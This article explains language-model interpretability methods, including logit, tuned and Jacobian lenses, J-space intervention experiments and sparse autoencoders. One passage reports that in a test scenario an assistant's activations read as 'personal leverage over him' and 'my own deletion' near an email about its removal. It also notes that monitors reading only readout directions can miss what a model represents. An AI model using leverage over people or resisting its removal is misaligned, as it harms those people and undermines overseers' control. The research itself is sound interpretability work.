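# What sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and natural-language autoencoders reveal beyond a language model's readout directions

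## How a model's internal state is read through its vocabulary

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. In between, it performs billions of arithmetic operations, and the intermediate results, or internal states, are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability research tries to establish what those numbers represent and how they lead to a response. One family of methods, called lenses, translates an internal state into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary that the state disposes the model to say. Such a list takes little compute to produce and often makes sense to a reader, but it covers only a small part of the state. Researchers study the rest with other tools. Sparse autoencoders break a state down into a few components from a large learned dictionary, attribution graphs trace how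 such components contribute to a particular response, and natural-language autoencoders describe a state in sentences.

### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The model first assigns each token a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

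Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works within a single position. Each block reads the vector, computes an update and adds that update back in. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares it to a memory that every block reads from and writes to. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

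After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its row with the rescaled vector, so it is high when the two point the same way. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Each row of W_U therefore acts as a readout direction for the last layer, a direction in activation space that measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to say that row's token.

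Activations in the middle of the network hold much more than a prediction of the next word. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, gives the example of the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model already retrieves both basketball and Chicago, before the text has shown which fact the sentence will need. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation of how one vector could hold all of this. It proposes that each property has its own direction, or feature, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the features that apply at that point. There are more features than dimensions, so the features cannot all be perpendicular, but interference stays tolerable because only a few are active at a time. The hypothesis holds approximately at best, but in many experiments, adding or removing a single direction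 does strengthen or suppress a single concept.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest way to read a middle layer is to pretend that it is the last one. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation h_ℓ, where ℓ is the number of the layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

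*J-Space* runs it on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top tokens are tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. The architecture doesn't require this. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that only the last layers have to line up with W_U, and that earlier layers can rotate and mix the information in whatever way suits the next computation. It cites Belrose and colleagues, who found that the logit lens favours certain tokens regardless of content, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM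 and OPT.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It learns one affine map per layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), trained to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. But matching the final output can hide the model's intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the Claude models by their developer, Anthropic. On a prompt where the model has to get from Mars to the colour red, the tuned lens ranks "red" first from early on and crowds out "Mars", the step an investigator would want to see. They also found that in roughly the first third of the network the learned matrix does almost nothing, and the tuned lens's better predictions there come only from the constant vector, which is the same whatever text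 the model is given.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built their own lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, on cause and effect. Nudge an activation slightly and the nudge travels through the remaining layers, and through attention to later positions, until it shifts the final vectors. For very small nudges the relation is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it completely. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the activation. The J-lens averages this matrix:

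$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\partial h_{\text{final},t'} \,/\, \partial h_{\ell,t}\,\big]$$

Here t is the position of the nudge, t′ is the same or a later position where the effect arrives, and the average, written E, runs over both and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, the lens puts this matrix in place of all the layers that would have followed:

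$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one per token, which are the readout directions for layer ℓ. On the spider prompt in Gemma, "spiders" appears in the J-lens list at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, well before the logit lens shows anything similar.

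Averaging Jacobians over contexts separates a general disposition from one-off effects, which a single prompt's Jacobian mixes together. Suppose nudging along some direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The effect is strong in each context's Jacobian but cancels out in the average. By contrast, a direction that raises the score by 0.3 in every context has an average effect of 0.3. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) expresses how strongly the lens responds to a direction as a product of three factors: the average size of the direction's effect, its steadiness across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. If any factor is near zero, the lens barely responds, so a direction whose effect depends heavily on context can matter for each response and still be missing from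 the readout.

Researchers disagree about what the averaged matrix represents mathematically. A single Jacobian is valid only near the activation where it was computed, but the lens applies the average to whole activations anywhere in the space. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) justify this step with a theorem that if activations are Gaussian, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of future final-layer states. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians being averaged.

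Nanda prefers the J-lens to the tuned lens because a regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including results that later layers have yet to compute. An infinitesimal nudge leaves no room for this further processing. The theorem implies that the average slope and the regression slope would be equal, and this advantage would vanish, if the Gaussian assumption held and future outputs depended on this one activation alone, but real activations meet neither condition.

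Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on its intended task using six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, though its margin over the logit lens was modest on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider an advantage because they were not looking for the output. The J-lens also needs few prompts. Ten were enough for it to outperform both other lenses, and Nanda's team used 25 to reproduce several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda attributes most of the measured advantage over the logit lens to counting effects on later tokens.

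The lens does not work on every model or at every layer. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Even in the Claude models, readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or the lens cannot read what they hold. Later theory suggests that the lens is at least part of the problem, since Yan and colleagues show that the errors of a linear, averaged map grow with the distance between the layer and the output. Repairs to the lens point the same way. *R-Lens* changes only how the derivatives pass backwards through the network, and gets clearer early readouts from the same kind of matrix. The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey uses a similar backward pass, but also sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and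 weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the J++-lens depends on a set of labelled tasks, whereas the original lens needs only ordinary text.

### What lies inside J-space and what lies outside

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, because the vocabulary is larger than the length of the vector. Together they can span the whole space, in which case some weighted sum of them reproduces any activation exactly. Without a further restriction, nothing would count as outside the readout directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the sum in two ways. It may use only a small number k of vectors, and no weight may be negative. With v₁, v₂ and so on for the J-lens vectors of a layer, J-space is the set

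$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i \;:\; |S| \le k,\; a_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

where S is any choice of at most k tokens, and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the point of this set nearest to it. The difference between the two is the part outside the readout directions.

For example, in a plane with four readout vectors, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and with k = 1, J-space consists of the two axes. The point in J-space nearest to (3, 0.2) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.2). The remainder's squared length is 0.04 out of 9.04, so 0.4% of the activation lies outside J-space. For (2, 2), the nearest points are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Either one leaves a remainder with a squared length of 4 out of 8, so half the activation lies outside. "Outside" means only that a short nonnegative sum of readout vectors approximates the activation poorly,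 not that the activation is perpendicular to all four vectors, which is true only of zero.

The answer also depends on k, the number of vectors allowed in the sum. If k is 2, (2, 2) lies wholly inside J-space, as does every other point of the plane. If k is 1, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both in J-space but their sum is not, so J-space is not a linear subspace. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes it as a union of cones, one for each permitted choice of vectors. According to the paper, a concept's high rank in the readout should not be treated as membership of J-space. It reports a correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's rank and its weight in the sparse sum, and that weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. This is partly because J-lens vectors overlap, so several near-synonyms can rank high even though the sum may need only one of them.

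To measure how much of a real activation a sum of J-lens vectors leaves out, Gurnee and colleagues added vectors to the sum one at a time and stopped when the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. In the middle and later layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, the median stopping point was around 25 vectors. Those vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. Variance here corresponds to squared length in the example. A short list of words therefore leaves out at least nine tenths of a typical activation.

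Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as a few dozen concepts at a time. The measurements support a narrower claim about vectors, since many active vectors can stand for a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far, counting every layer in the range, and one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one 80-word category, nearly all 80 appeared in the readout within the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached.

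The 10% figure also doesn't measure importance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction that survives the averaging may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, because directions aren't selected by variance. Intervention experiments show that the small J-space component has a disproportionate effect on some kinds of task. Much of the large remainder appears to be grammar and bookkeeping, judging by a comparison with sparse autoencoder features, but it can also include concepts that the model could easily put into words using more than one token. For example, "blackmail" has no J-lens vector of its own in the Claude models, and the readout shows the fragment "black". The full word appeared when Gurnee and colleagues built a separate direction for each of some 12,700 common words by averaging the activations just before each word.

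### Changing an activation on purpose

A readout shows what an activation resembles. To find out whether the model uses that content, researchers change the activation in the middle of a run, let the remaining layers proceed and compare the responses. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, so that h becomes h + αv, with α setting the strength. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along v. Swapping exchanges two concepts: it reads the activation's coordinates along two directions, trades them, and leaves everything else as it was. For directions v_s and v_t the formula is

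$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [v_s\; v_t], \quad c = V^{\dagger} h$$

where σ trades the two entries of c, and V†, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the right coordinates even when the two directions are not perpendicular.

If the first direction is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), steering the point (3, 0.2) by 2 along the second direction gives (3, 2.2). Ablating the first direction gives (0, 0.2), and swapping the two coordinates gives (0.2, 3). In a real model, the other several thousand dimensions stay unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the "spider" and "ant" vectors changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

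All three operations work just as well on directions from other sources, including sparse autoencoders, but the results depend on how well the direction captures the concept. Nanda expects errors in the direction to do more damage in these operations than in reading. If a J-lens vector captures a concept imperfectly, ablating it removes only a fraction of the concept, and steering along it also adds the error. A change in the response therefore means little until the experimenters have compared it with the effect of a random direction, or another control, at the same strength.

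### Represented, used, reportable

Information is represented in an activation if some procedure can recover it. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations, can show this. The information is used if changing it changes the model's response. Showing this requires an intervention, because a probe can recover information that no later layer uses. The information is reportable if the model can put it into words when prompted to. The J-lens finds directions that generally lead to words, so it is most directly relevant to reportability.

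A model can represent a concept and act on it without the concept appearing in its readouts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that set up an adjective as its next word. When asked which word came next, the model answered "unacceptable", an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readouts. When asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" and related tokens appeared in the readouts at three positions in the same passage. The model had represented the grammatical category and acted on it in both cases.

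## Intervention experiments inside and outside the readout directions

Sonnet 4.5 supplied an adjective as the next word although no readout contained the word "adjective", so it was using a concept that the lens did not show. Readouts alone cannot establish which part of the activation produced the answer. To find out, experimenters have to change one part and leave the other alone, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the Claude models. The J-space part had most of the influence when the model had to name a concept or reason with it, even though this part holds at most a tenth of a typical activation's variance. Overwriting the J-space content made almost no difference when the model continued a text or checked it for consistency.

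### Splitting a concept into two parts

To study verbal report, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. It answered "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby at every token position, it answered "Rugby". This shows that J-lens vectors can determine the model's report, but a direction outside J-space that encodes the same concept might do so equally well.

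To compare the two, they needed a representation of each concept that did not come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights and a remainder. The sum accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. They repeated the swap with each part separately, at equal strength, and counted it as successful when the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

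A second experiment used 90 two-hop questions, in which the model has to work out an unstated intermediate concept before it can answer, as with the spider and its eight legs. Each concept's representation was the average activation over other prompts that imply the same concept through different clues, minus the average over all intermediate concepts. A sum of 25 J-lens vectors typically explained 10–15% of the representation's variance. A swap succeeded if the model's top answer became the one that fits the new concept.

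Changing only the remainder might still work indirectly, if later layers use it to rebuild the concept in J-space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the remainder swaps while clamping the concept's J-lens coordinates to their values from an undisturbed run.

| What the experimenters swapped | Naming an item: success | Two-hop questions: success |
|---|---|---|
| Original J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
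| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

A large share of the variance therefore does not imply a large effect. However, the J-space part holds 6.5% of a vector's variance and so has about a quarter of its length, while the remainder has about 97% of it. Comparing the two at equal strength means giving them the same length, which enlarges the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The test measures each part's effect per unit of length, and their contributions in an undisturbed run may be less unequal.

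Another experiment partly addresses this concern. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, injected a concept while it read the user's message, and asked what it detected. Injecting only the part of the concept's vector in J-space led to correct reports nearly as often as injecting the J-lens vectors themselves, while injecting the remainder led to few, even at several times the strength.

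The naming test also favours J-space by construction, because the lens selects directions for their average effect on output tokens and the test requires the model to output such a token. The two-hop result is better evidence because the vector for "ant" has to produce a different word, "6". Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This counts against the objection that the intermediate's vector already contains some of the answer, since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

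Changing the remainder alone redirected 28% of the two-hop answers, so later layers do use it. The clamp shows that most of this influence passes through J-space. But the clamp also keeps the original concept in J-space at its usual strength, so the remainder points to one concept and J-space to another. The 6% figure therefore shows that J-space usually prevails when the two conflict. It doesn't measure how much the remainder could influence the answer if J-space held neither concept.

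### Why a small component can have a large effect

The effect of a direction depends on which later parts of the network read it. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions of equal length into the next layer's MLP block and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, the block amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. It amplified the output directions of individual neurons in the previous layer about as much as random directions.

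Attention spreads the same content across token positions. Researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads in these layers that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. The model then reported an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off random heads did not lower the rate. The model's first choice of next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

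Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, shows that a direction can control a model's response without having a word attached to it, provided that some component reads it. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, then added new components by writing their weights directly. The model uses only about a quarter of the width of its residual stream, so two added components can communicate along a randomly chosen direction that the trained components do not read. In one construction, an added attention head marks a token and an added unit two layers higher reads the mark, so that an edit takes effect only where that token has appeared earlier in the text.

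An installed circuit proves only that such a channel is possible. Oskin also measured what drives the units that the same model learned in training. A little over a quarter of the input that drives a unit falls on tokens that share a recognisable category. The rest has no name in the vocabulary, but sorting it by the component that supplies it reveals grammatical categories.

The choice of coordinates can hide such connections. Oskin scored what one mid-network component passes to another. When he used the unembedding matrix for the writing component and the reading component's own layer for the reading component, the correlation was −0.02, as if the two were unconnected. When he scored both in the reading component's coordinates, the correlation was 0.28, and the connections beat a random control in 76% of cases. These results come from a small model, and the readout directions here are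 rows of the unembedding matrix, not J-lens vectors. But they show that an investigator can find nothing along the readout directions because of using the wrong coordinates.

### Tasks that continue without the readout directions

To find out which tasks depend on J-space, Gurnee and colleagues chose a piece of information that several tasks use, the language of a short passage. The language is evident from the text but never stated. They asked different questions after a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens vectors for Spanish and French on the tokens of each question.

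After the swap, the model named the language of the passage as French. It gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the named language and the answers inferred from it followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection barely changed. The word "Spanish" was about equally common in the readouts for all the tasks, so its presence there did not show whether the model was using it.

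The swap covered only the question, so the model could in principle have continued in Spanish by using the J-space content at the passage's positions. A character-counting experiment ruled out this possibility for a different task by applying a swap at every position, which left the model's line breaks unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a broader test, in which they removed J-space content without choosing a concept in advance. At each token position, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens so that the answer stayed available. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores hardly changed for multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, or finding an answer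 within a given passage.

Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnets, falling well below the normal level of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. School mathematics problems were much less affected when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps contained the intermediate results. Around 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, so removing ten leaves some J-space content behind. The model may still be using that content when it does a task well, so the test gives stronger evidence that a task needs J-space than that it doesn't.

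A model can also need a concept's J-lens vector for one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model 63 sentences that each implied a concept without naming it, as croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower imply France. They removed the concept's J-lens vector in the early part of the middle layers, from 38% to 54% of the way through the network. The model could still name the country when asked, but when told to name a country the sentence did not describe, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Removing the vector in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Evidently, some other representation carries the concept through the earlier layers well enough for the model to name it, but the model needs the J-lens vector to avoid naming it.

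### What an instruction changes

An instruction can alter the J-space content without altering the model's underlying representation of a text. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same with verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, using 24 texts for each of the four properties. At the text's tokens, they measured the strength of the J-lens vectors that name the imagined property, such as "python". At the same tokens, they also applied a linear probe that separates real examples of the property from counterexamples, after removing the probe's J-space component.

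The instruction typically raised the J-lens measurement by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Genuine examples, such as real Python code, moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. A monitor that reads only J-space could therefore mistake an imagined property for a property of the text, or miss a property that the model does represent.

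*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), a study of how models keep track of several people or things in a story, reports a similar selectivity that depends on the question asked. At the tokens that describe one character, the model holds two sets of information in largely perpendicular directions, one about that character and one about the previous character. A linear probe can read a trait such as "tall" from either set. The model uses only the current-character set when asked directly whether anyone in the story is tall. It also uses the previous-character set when asked about the relation between neighbours, such as who came after Alice or whether two traits conflict.

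Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with J-space, since in both cases a direct question fails to elicit information that the activation contains. The parallel is limited because the previous-character set does contribute to spoken answers to some questions, such as the one about Alice, though not to others. A model's failure to report something when asked one way is weak evidence that it cannot report it.

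### Concepts longer than one token

Some content counts as outside J-space only because the J-lens has no vector for it. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same country swap, such as France for China, to prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and ran similar tests with months, animals and number words. Of 192 swaps, 76 produced the right new answer at normal strength and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none of 48. Swaps failed mainly where the original concept's J-lens vector was barely active before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers outside J-space, or it represents them in directions that differ from the vectors for the number tokens.

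The template lens, which recovered "blackmail" as a whole word, gives longer words directions of their own. To build them, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word, and averaged the activations at the end of the passages. The direction for a word w is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the average over all the passages, Σ is the covariance of the activations and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a great deal whatever the word. If activations were Gaussian and the probability of saying the word depended on this one activation alone, the result would approximate a J-lens vector for the whole word.

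On a prompt whose unstated intermediate was photosynthesis, the J-lens showed at best the fragment "phot", while the template lens ranked the full word first. Swapping the template directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. Across 126 prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, the J-lens was much less successful on longer words, while the template lens's success rate stayed roughly constant.

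Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer. It also ranks a few irrelevant words high on many texts, and its vocabulary has to be chosen in advance. The oracle lens removes the need for a preset vocabulary by using two more trained models. The first learns to turn any phrase into a template direction and is then frozen. The second learns to propose phrases whose directions, in a nonnegative sum, reconstruct as much of the activation as possible.

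For Haiku 4.5, the proposed phrases explained 31% of the variance on average. This figure is not comparable with the 10% ceiling for the J-lens, because it is measured on activations rescaled by their covariance. The phrases can be much more specific than single tokens. In a test scenario where an AI assistant learns of an executive's affair, the oracle lens produces "personal leverage over him". At punctuation marks and line ends, it sometimes produces a comment on the situation. At the timestamp of an email scheduling the assistant's removal, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", although the text the model generated from that point contained nothing like it.

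*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids most of this preparation. Its method, Concept Lens, takes high-ranking fragments from an existing lens and has the model complete them into candidate phrases, with the original prompt as context. It then places each candidate in a fixed prompt followed by a neutral sentence about Paris, records the activations during that sentence, and scores how well they match the activation under study. Because the score does not depend on how readily the model generated the phrase, the method is less likely to accept a guess that merely suits the prompt.

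Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 prompts in each of five open models. It placed the right concept among the top ten entries in 36.6% of cases when built on the J-lens and 54.5% when built on the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Many of the failures occurred because the search never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added the phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases. The activation usually contained the information, but whether it appeared in the readout depended on the lens and the search.

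The definition of J-space supports the same conclusion. For a fixed number of vectors in the sum, adding a direction to the vocabulary can reduce the distance from an activation to the nearest point of J-space but cannot increase it. The remainder is therefore largest for the single-token vocabulary, and each useful phrase added reduces it.

### Two lenses, one activation

The text used to build a lens also affects what it shows. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) built Jacobian lenses from English text and from Chinese text and applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese lens ranked the city's Chinese name first. On Ministral-3-8B, an open model, the English and Chinese lenses ranked different tokens first for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer.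 Two lenses built from different samples of the same language did so for only 1–10%.

The lenses sometimes differ only in which token they give for the same underlying component. He and colleagues split each row of the unembedding matrix into components that many tokens share, and measured how much each component added to a token's score. The same component contributed most to both top tokens in the London example, in 44% of the cases where the lenses disagreed on Qwen3.5-9B, and in about 60% of those on Ministral.

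This undermines one inference from the readouts. On a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", Gurnee and colleagues found the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers and suggested that the model in some sense thinks in English. The language of the top token cannot establish this if it changes with the text used to build the lens. Nanda had already raised another possible problem, that English tokens may have longer vectors and so reach the top of the list more easily. The accompanying intervention still shows that the model uses something along those directions, whatever language their labels are in, because swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from the word for "big" to the word for "long".

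J-space also depends on the average Jacobian, because a different average gives different J-lens vectors and therefore a different set of sparse sums. The shares of variance and the success rates in the splitting experiments are specific to one lens. With a lens built from other text, some of the remainder might fall in J-space, and some of the J-space part might fall outside it.

### Criticism and replication on open models

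According to AXR Lab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel considers the idea of a workspace in language models trivial because its definition keeps little beyond what naturally accompanies reportability. Hoel also points out that the ordinary logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and that the workspace layers were chosen after the fact. Gurnee and colleagues concede the last two points, but their interventions do show differences between the lenses. Removing a J-lens direction on two-hop questions disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction, and J-lens swaps changed the answer more often in all three sizes of Claude.

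Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether J-space is a workspace. They attribute the lens's results to its tendency to pick out directions with consistent effects. This explanation is compatible with the swap and clamp experiments, which don't depend on calling J-space a workspace.

Anthropic has not released the weights of the Claude models, so outside researchers have to repeat the experiments on open models. The code repository *JLence* reimplements the lens from its description for four small Qwen and Gemma models, and its Jacobians agree with direct numerical estimates to within 1–2%. Gong and colleagues also swapped the directions they had derived for multi-token concepts, and their open models' answers shifted towards those associated with the new concept.

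Nanda, whose review Anthropic commissioned, finds the evidence for a working memory of intermediate concepts compelling and regards the J-lens as a noisy approximation to it. Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for the two-hop swaps. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities, without first identifying France. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well. In the middle layers of the Claude models, swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But when Nanda's team reproduced the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the simpler explanation remains open for those prompts.

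## Feature inventories from sparse autoencoders

The swap experiments on J-space measure the combined influence of everything outside it, but they don't show what that remainder contains. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can list the contents because it learns its dictionary of features from the activations. This learning doesn't use the vocabulary, so a feature can represent a property that has no word of its own.

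### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train on activations from a finished language model, usually from the residual stream after one chosen layer. Its first part, the encoder, turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, with one entry per feature:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of W_enc is a detector for one feature. Its inner product with h is large when the feature's pattern is present. The function f sets weak or negative results to zero, so only a few entries of z remain. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those entries:

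$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z gives the amount to add.

Training adjusts both parts to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this term ensures that the features in z are also present in the activation. The second term adds up the entries of z, so it penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some designs enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries, and a JumpReLU SAE discards every entry below a learned threshold.

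Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at a typical scale in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Their dictionaries had 32 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, or 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B, both open models. They aimed for 80 to 320 active features per token. Training one SAE on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

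The loss can favour components other than those the model uses. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), for a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of 5λ. The single feature has the lower loss even if the model treats the two components as separate properties.

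### Labelling features from text

Training produces unlabeled directions. To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what they have in common. Language models now do most of this work. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such passages for each feature and asked for a short description. They then gave a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to predict which ones did. A feature's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5. One of their fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90.

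A feature's label describes the passages that activate it, so it can be any phrase that fits them. For example, one feature in a Claude model is active on the loop variable of a for-loop that counts down. The pattern is obvious from the passages, but no single token means this, so the list of tokens that a lens returns cannot describe it.

A high score is easier to get than it looks, because the 50 passages that do not activate the feature are random. For the countdown feature, the label "computer code" would rule out most random web text and score well, although it misses nearly everything specific about the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates explanations from a feature's decoder direction.

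### A census of a million features

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses SAEs to estimate how many of a model's features lie in J-space. Gurnee and colleagues passed each feature's decoder direction through the J-lens, which gave a score s_t for every token t in the vocabulary V. They then measured how sharply the scores peak, using the excess kurtosis:

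$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V}\left(\frac{s_t - \bar s}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

where s̄ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. The fourth power gives great weight to a few extreme scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, κ is 0. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, moving just five of them to 26 standard deviations above the mean raises κ to about 21. A high κ therefore means that the feature points at a handful of tokens, and a low κ means that its effect is spread thinly over the whole vocabulary.

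The feature that automated labelling named "numeric constraints and ranges" has a κ of 20.9, at the 99.9th percentile. Its top tokens are forms of the word "limit" in several languages. It is active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model is not about to write "limit". The features for the countdown variable (κ of 0.3), section headings in academic papers (0.3) and the first digit of a page range in a citation (0.5) are at the low end, and their top tokens are unrelated to what activates them.

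Most of the million features at layer 50, halfway through the network, have a low κ. Some features with a high κ only push the model towards its next word. Gurnee and colleagues classed a feature as one of these output features if the actual next token was among the feature's top ten tokens in more than 10% of its strongest activations. With output features excluded, the share of features above a kurtosis threshold starts to rise a little over a third of the way through the network and peaks at about 15% of the dictionary. The other 85% includes the output features, so the share of the dictionary that lies outside the readout directions is smaller than that.

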